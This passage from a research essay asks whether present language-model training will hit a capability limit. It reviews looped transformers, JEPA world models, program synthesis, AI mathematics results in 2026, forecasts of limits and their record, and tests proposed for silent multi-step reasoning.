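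| Few reusable algorithms | Program synthesis | The form of what a system learns |

### Running the same layers again

A model that reasons in writing has to squeeze each result into a token before it can return to the first layer. Latent reasoning skips the token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes an early version, Coconut, which feeds the network's final vector straight back in as the next input. A looped transformer instead repeats a block of layers for every token. In one design that Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested, the network runs two ordinary layers, then a block of four layers four times, then two more ordinary layers:

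2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20

The computation is 20 layers deep, but the network stores weights for only eight.

Circuit findings give some support to this remedy. A standard model often needs a fact after the layer that stores it has run. A looped model runs that layer again, so one copy of the fact is enough. Consistent with this, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that their looped models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, the same as standard models, but were much better at combining facts.

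The two Ouro models are looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four loops. Before any reasoning training, the larger one scored 90.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 62.3% for the standard Qwen3-8B. On a broad test of knowledge, the larger Ouro model scored 74.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 76.6%. After reasoning training, Ouro scored 50.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and Qwen3-8B scored 66.7%. Ouro and Qwen3-8B also had different training data, so looping may not explain all of the difference.

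Nor is the comparison as lopsided as the parameter counts suggest. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro saves memory, not computing power. For equal computation, looping has so far come out behind on predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 small models and fitted

L = E + A / (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^α + B / D^β

where N₁ counts the parameters that the network uses once per token, N₂ those in the loop, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through one block would be worth four separate blocks. If it were 0, the extra passes would be worthless. The best fit was φ = 0.46, so four passes are worth

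4^0.46 ≈ 1.9

blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as a standard one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as a standard one with a billion. An improved connection between loops raised φ to 0.65, so the penalty isn't fixed. *CHASE* (2026) also found that deeper standard models predict text better for the same computation, although looped ones held their own on other tasks.

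Looping looks better when memory is the constraint. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped model with a standard transformer, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of data. The looped model scored 2.99 points higher on a collection of benchmarks.

The most important question for the argument about serial depth is whether a model can use more loops than it had in training. The results so far are discouraging. On the 2024 edition of the same mathematics examination, the larger Ouro model scored 52% with two loops, 70% with three and 65% with four, the number used in training. With eight it scored 39%. Prairie and colleagues likewise found that the gains from extra loops level off. The architecture allows any number of loops, but these models have learned to use only a few, so the limit now comes from training rather than from what the architecture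 can express.

### Predicting the effects of actions

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace the training objective. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* that he defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. A network that generates realistic video and one that plans a robot's movements can both be called world models.

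LeCun's design is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. Let x be what a camera shows now, a an action, and y what the camera shows afterwards. An encoder E turns each image into a vector, and a predictor P tries to get from one vector to the other. Training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Since the target is a vector and not the image itself, the encoder can leave out details such as the light on a table top. It could also leave out everything, because giving the same vector for every image would make the error zero. Designers add a constraint to prevent this. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) requires the vectors to spread out evenly in all directions. To plan, the system tries out possible actions in the predictor and picks one that should bring it closest to the goal.

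TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) gives the main results for V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot data. It controlled robot arms that picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories with 65–80% success. On contact-heavy visual planning tasks, LeWAM raised the success rate to 89.7%, from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On long-horizon tasks, the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so LeWAM still failed more than half the time.

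None of these figures compares a JEPA with a language model of similar size, and the tasks hardly overlap. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to find out what the approach can achieve, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

LeCun's case rests mainly on how quickly people learn. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. In the same speech, reported in ITHome's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he granted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, which narrows the alleged limit to the physical world.

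Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours its author had to log for a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 100,000 times as much practice. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so slow learning looks like a problem with deep learning in general. JEPA has it too, since the million hours of video it trained on would take 114 years to watch.

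Findings about incoherent world models don't clearly favour JEPA either. The transformers that distorted the map of Manhattan or failed to learn Newton's law did better after changes to their training data or inputs, with the same architecture and the same training objective of predicting the next step in a sequence.

### Searching without a target

Of the proposals, Kenneth Stanley's rests most directly on looking inside networks. He co-authored the study by Kumar's group in which a network that evolved on Picbreeder and drew a skull had a cleaner internal structure than a network trained to copy the image. In his view, the problem is that training aims at a fixed target from the start.

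An open-ended search has no such target. It keeps a collection of candidates, varies them, and saves any variations that do something new or interesting as starting points for later ones. On Picbreeder, people decided what was interesting.

Open-ended search by random variation is hard to scale. A gradient descent step takes about three times the computation of a forward pass, but it gives a direction of improvement for every parameter, whereas testing a random variation takes one forward pass and gives only one score for the whole network. The difference hardly matters for a picture network with a few dozen connections, but it is enormous for a model with a billion parameters. A compromise would be to keep gradient descent and use open-ended search only to choose the next tasks. That might look much like existing reinforcement learning with a more varied supply of problems, so it is unclear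 whether it would count as a change of paradigm.

The skull experiment is weak evidence for a new paradigm. It supports the diagnosis for small networks that draw pictures, but it includes no comparison with language models of any size.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who helped build the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In a 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience", Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that agents would come to learn mostly from the results of their actions, and keep learning this way for months or years.

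AlphaZero is the model for this. It learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. RLVR already works in a similar way, except that it starts from a model that has read a great deal of human text. It is not obvious that anyone can do without that start. When a program plays itself at Go, every game has a winner, so even random play produces something to learn from. A network with random weights that has to write a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 would hit on it once in

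100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

attempts. Without partial credit or easier tasks, it would never earn a reward. Silver's programme needs a source of graded experience for the world at large that works as well as self-play does for Go.

There are no results yet to compare with those of language models. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts the company's value at $5 billion.

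Continual learning is a separate idea, though the same people often support both. A model could learn continually from human text, and AlphaZero stopped learning when its training ended. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, points out that people have no separate learning mode. Models can already use new information in the prompt or their notes, but Hooker distinguishes this from learning that changes the model's lasting behaviour. Hooker says continual learning currently mostly means retraining on more data, which is expensive.

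The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose an old skill needs a certain weight to be positive, but new training pushes it below zero. If training no longer includes examples of the old skill, nothing pushes the weight back up. Sutton considers this "totally curable", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture firm Sequoia Capital. The proposed cure builds on continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used neurons so that the network can still learn. Protecting skills it has already learned is a somewhat different problem, so his confidence seems premature.

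Sutton and Javed also argue for continual learning on grounds that don't depend on circuits. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. If they are right, even a network full of perfectly general algorithms would need to keep learning.

### Writing programs

Chollet's remedy, program synthesis, aims to produce reusable algorithms. It searches for a short program that reproduces a set of examples. If a puzzle shows three grids and their transformed versions, the search might test "find the largest shape, recolour it, flip it" against all three. A program that passes is explicit, and later programs can use it as a part.

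The number of candidates is the main problem. With 50 basic operations, there are

50¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷

programs of ten steps. A neural network can help by suggesting likely operations. If it narrowed each step to three, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs would remain.

Results on Chollet's puzzles have improved very quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It relied on artificial training data and further training at test time, which is a limited form of learning during use. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline and used open-source AI.

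Some very small systems have also done well. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters and repeatedly refines its answer, got about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of Llama3-8B, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. However, such models do little except solve these puzzles.

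Program synthesis may not be much of an alternative to the current paradigm, because it increasingly takes place within it. SOAR, which solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, uses a language model to write its programs and then trains the model on its own searches. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of the ARC-AGI-3 games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model can evidently write down a general rule and then follow it, whatever happens inside its forward passes.

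Chollet's argument depends on how systems perform on unfamiliar tasks, not on findings about circuits. He published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, before researchers had traced the arithmetic heuristics, to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The heuristics fit his diagnosis but add little to his argument.

### People who expect present methods to be enough

Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Wang responded that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that he sees them as specialist know-how, plumbing and experimentation.

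The proof is good evidence against the simplest version of Silver's objection, that a model trained on human text can't go beyond what people know. It is weaker evidence for Wang's conclusion about "every field", because RLVR works best where a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics but not in a laboratory or on a building site. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for 2027 on what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

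Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and suggests that language models may reach human-level AI before any alternative is ready. Both camps also have money at stake, since Wang's employer pitches investors on the promise of the present technology, while LeCun's and Silver's start-ups pitch them on its limits.

Some of the disagreement is only about cost. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says pretraining still brings gains. Hooker answers that nobody will make their model four times as large next year, as developers used to do, even if a larger one would be somewhat better. If that is the whole objection, the limit is one of efficiency and could shift without a change of paradigm.

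## Predictions of a limit, their record, and the tests that would decide

LeCun's and Silver's start-ups are bets that present methods will stall. Others have forecast this for years, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. But a forecast can be proven wrong only if it has a named task and a date, and very few predictions of a limit have both.

### Predictions from behaviour

Nearly all of these predictions rest on models' errors rather than on interpretability findings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he drew further support from a 2025 Apple study that tested reasoning models on classic puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing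 a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none with eight, and giving models the solution procedure did not help. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or OpenAI's o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "truly remote".

A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. If a model got each move right with the same probability, independently of the others, doubling the number of moves would roughly square its success rate. A rate of 80% would fall to

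0.8² = 64%

and not to almost nothing. So random slips can't explain the whole collapse. The models may have lost track of the position, or stopped short of writing out such a long answer, and success rates alone don't show which. One reader replied that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the eight-disc puzzle and supplied code for it.

Marcus grants that many people also fail the puzzle with eight discs, but he wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. A model that writes a correct program and runs it has that reliability on this puzzle, and the current paradigm, as defined here, includes tools.

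*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collects similar failures from models of about the same period. Asked for the shortest solution to a small sliding puzzle, GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves and called that the minimum, although 15 are enough. Claude also failed when given the puzzle directly, because it didn't use a method it was able to describe. When first asked in general terms how to solve such puzzles, it described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

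The post infers that current approaches won't reach AGI without new breakthroughs. It also warns that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" against this, because developers can train a model on any published task. That worry is reasonable, but it lets failures count for the claim without letting successes count against it. It would be fairer to fix the type of task in advance and write the problems only after the model has finished training.

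### Predictions from circuits

The "GLUT-of-circuits" view predicts a plateau. This prediction is the clearest example of a forecast based on a model's internal structure, but it includes no task or date, so it has not yet been confirmed or refuted.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training won't teach future transformers to search graphs, which is closer to a proper forecast because it names a task. But they based this mainly on seeing training fail as the graphs grew, and the mechanism they had traced was general. Circuit findings therefore have almost no record, good or bad, of predicting a limit.

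### The record in mathematics

Forecasts have faced their hardest test in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score was 2% before o3, 24% with o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

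The table compares some forecasts with what happened. The first two come from Todd and the others from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem like a Millennium problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
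| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 40% a year earlier |
| The mathematician Terence Tao, 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in perhaps 2050 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance of another Millennium problem by the end of the year | November 2026 |

Like the sceptics, these people expected too little progress, though none of them was predicting a limit. Some forecasts were accurate, however, including the median forecast that Epoch AI collected for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was 40%, almost exactly the real score.

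Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the advance in mathematics, and that Marcus, a sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's judgement proved wrong within about 15 months.

The boundary of what AI could solve in mathematics moved quickly in 2026. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model had tried other major problems without success, that it had not yet solved a Millennium problem, and that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each attempt (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, the next month.

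*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes how work on about 4,000 problems yielded 722 manuscripts in October, with an average of three hours of computing per solution. Even if every manuscript settled a separate problem, the model failed on more than 80% of the problems it tried. Forecasters could infer very little from a failure in August about what more computing or a better model would do by November.

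Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

This refutes any version of the limit under which models trained in the current way can't help prove what experts had failed to prove. Sceptics now question how new the ideas are. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, relays the computer scientist Cal Newport's comments on a Paul Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May. The conjecture had stood for 80 years, and most people who worked on it believed it and tried to prove it. The model persistently applied and extended existing techniques in search of a counterexample.

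Newport may well be right that familiar techniques and great patience were enough to settle an 80-year-old question. But that would weaken the case for a limit, because it would mean that chaining circuits can achieve more than the argument's fourth premise allows.

The later proofs may contain more new mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many things "that people had toyed with" but never put together. His first impression was that the full proof works quite differently. In March, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians will need months to find out whether the 17 million lines contain either.

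### Where progress lags

Proofs suit RLVR unusually well because a program can grade them. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best agent still falls short on most projects, but the top score rose more than 16-fold in a year. These two figures show no sign of a plateau, or of models getting worse at work that is hard to grade.

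Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to change Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, as one would expect if training added local rules. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise from large, current models. But it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and behaviour alone doesn't show whether separate circuits are the cause.

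So a defender of a limit can still hold several positions. The limit may apply only to what a network computes in one forward pass. It may apply to tasks that are expensive to grade, or further progress may cost too much. A defender can also say that the paradigm has since changed, if its definition was fixed beforehand. None of these positions is absurd, but a defender needs to name a result that they would accept as refuting the one they hold.

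### Six tests

Each test below would bear on at least one premise of the argument. Researchers would have to fix its tasks, model sizes and passing score before seeing any results.

| Test | Would support a limit | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of general mechanisms in models of rising size | The share stays flat or falls | The share rises |
| Failures forecast from a circuit before anyone observes them | The failures occur, and larger models repeat them | Past scores predict failures just as well, or larger models avoid them |
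| Accuracy far outside the training range | It collapses where the traced mechanism runs out, at every model size | It holds, and researchers find a general mechanism that explains why |
| Silent reasoning steps as layers and data grow | The number of steps stalls | The number keeps rising |
| Removal of a suspected general mechanism | Unfamiliar tasks suffer no more than from random damage | Many unrelated tasks suffer, including unfamiliar ones |
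| Matched comparison with a rival method | The rival keeps improving where present training levels off | Present training keeps pace at the same cost |

No study has measured how the share of general mechanisms changes with model size. Such a study would need to test models well above seven billion parameters, the largest size in existing comparisons of circuits, on a random sample of tasks. The teams best placed to do this have shifted to other priorities. Lindsey says that Anthropic's group has moved from trying to understand networks fully towards work that should help with safety within 18 months. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's group made a similar change a year earlier.

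Forecasting a model's failures from its circuits would take fewer resources. For example, the periodic features Llama uses for addition have the same values for 14 and 114. From that alone, someone could predict that wrong answers will be off by exactly 100 more often than by, say, 70. To count as evidence for the circuit, the prediction should be more accurate than one from a person who has seen only the model's earlier mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues did part of this when they predicted on which sums accuracy would fall if they disabled certain neurons, but they caused those errors themselves. If a model ten times the size is no longer off by 100, the circuit was real but didn't limit what scaling could achieve.

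Researchers have tested accuracy outside the training range mostly on small networks. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that can repeat its layers as often as a problem requires. It learned to tell whether one point in a graph is reachable from another, using problems of one to five steps. It was perfect up to eight steps, provided it ran at least one repetition per step, which suggests it had learned a general procedure. But at ten steps its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. If the number of repetitions were the only constraint, adding more should have kept it accurate, so an account of the mechanism has to explain what else limited it. On a different task, accuracy declined gradually, and a model trained to a depth of eight was still over 90% accurate at a depth of 14.

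The J-space experiments are a partial version of the removal test. Removal damaged performance on several unrelated tasks, which is evidence against the view that the model relies on a collection of independent rules. But the tasks were mostly familiar ones, and the more informative half of the test, on types of problem absent from the model's training, has yet to be done.

### What a matched comparison needs

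In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) shows how easily a comparison of rival methods can mislead. The study compared transformers with linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Allen-Zhu tuned each design separately and trained 64 models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens from the same dataset. The best linear models beat the transformers on standard benchmarks at every size.

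The ranking reversed on a simpler test, in which the models had to retrieve one of five people's birth years from the prompt. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the transformers were at least 99.5% accurate, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. The benchmarks mostly measured stored knowledge, so they didn't reveal this difference.

Almost every model failed when the task required one more step. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Every model scored within five points of that except the transformers with eight billion parameters, which reached about 50% but mostly lost the advantage once the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text.

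This may not be a limit that all these designs share, because the models had finished only pretraining, on text that seldom calls for such a step. In earlier experiments with artificial data that included multi-step examples, far smaller transformers learned the skill quickly, while the linear models struggled. A matched comparison should therefore use a skill that at least one competitor can learn, and include examples of it in training. Otherwise all the scores will be near chance, and the experiment can't be used to compare the methods.

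The study also found a way to improve the transformers themselves. Letting each token mix directly with the three before it, together with changing how the model encodes position, saved about 30% of the training tokens needed to reach a given score on a knowledge test at the largest size. The mixing layers added less than 0.2% to the parameters. Rivals to present training should be compared with a similarly improved version of it, since any advantage might otherwise come from a poorly tuned baseline.

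### Silent steps: a full design

The test of silent reasoning is the furthest along. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model is given the end point of one branch and must name the first point on that branch, without writing anything else. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the right one back step by step. The researchers trained each model on problems of a single length and counted only a correct final answer as success.

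A small transformer learned to handle three steps, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, handled seven. Models trained on problems of six to eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some problems with up to eight, so they could carry out longer searches than they could discover in training. Early in training on a long problem, partial progress gets no credit, so the model has little to build on.

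When the fine-tuned models failed on longer problems, they mostly named a later point on the right branch instead of the first one. A search that runs backwards and stops early would produce this mistake.

These figures may already be out of date. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because the models in the study differ in size, data and training, their results can't show what caused the improvement from three steps to seven.

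A controlled version would train transformers with 16, 32, 64 and 128 layers, all 4,096 numbers wide, on one trillion and on four trillion tokens. In Allen-Zhu's study, a 32-layer model of this width cost roughly $100,000 per trillion tokens. If cost grows in proportion to layers and tokens, the eight runs come to

(0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4) × (1 + 4) × $100,000 = $3.75 million

A 32-layer control of twice the width, with about as many parameters as the 128-layer model, would add $2 million to the cost. If the control did as well as the deepest model, that model's gains would be due to its extra parameters rather than its extra layers.

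The researchers would then fine-tune each model on star graphs with five branches, five times over with different random seeds. One set of runs would use problems of a single length, as Xu and colleagues did. Another would mix short problems with long ones, which let the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues search much further. For k branches, the score would be

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

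so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Xu and colleagues counted a model as capable at a given length if it was detectably better than chance. With five branches and 10,000 test problems, an accuracy of 22% would pass that standard, when guessing gives 20%. A skill of 0.5, or 60% accuracy, is a better threshold for a claim about what models can do. Let S be the greatest number of steps at which at least three of the five runs reach it.

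A model that used its layers strictly one step after another would manage eight times as many steps with 128 layers as with 16. The thresholds can be much more lenient than that:

- If S rises by no more than one step from 16 to 128 layers, with both amounts of text and both kinds of fine-tuning, the result supports a limit of learning.
- If S at least doubles in the runs on a single length, it counts against one.
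- If S doubles only when the training problems are mixed, the limit came from the data.

Any other pattern would leave the question open, unless S rose with the amount of text but not with layers. If S rose by one step for every fourfold increase in text, for example, going from 7 steps to 20 would take 4¹³, or about 67 million, times as much text, which would clearly be a limit of efficiency.

Correct answers alone wouldn't show that a model traces the path. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. On short problems, the researchers could find the intermediate results in those vectors. On problems of four or more steps, they found only a nearly final result, which the model combined with the last piece of input. For every model that passes, testers should therefore replace its representation of a point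 halfway along the correct branch with its representation of a point on another branch. If the model traces the path, its answer should switch to the other branch in most trials, and a random change of the same size should rarely cause that switch.

Even a clear stall would show a limit only on what a model can do in a single forward pass. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the search, the models learned to solve 20-step problems, the longest in the study, in 20 training updates.
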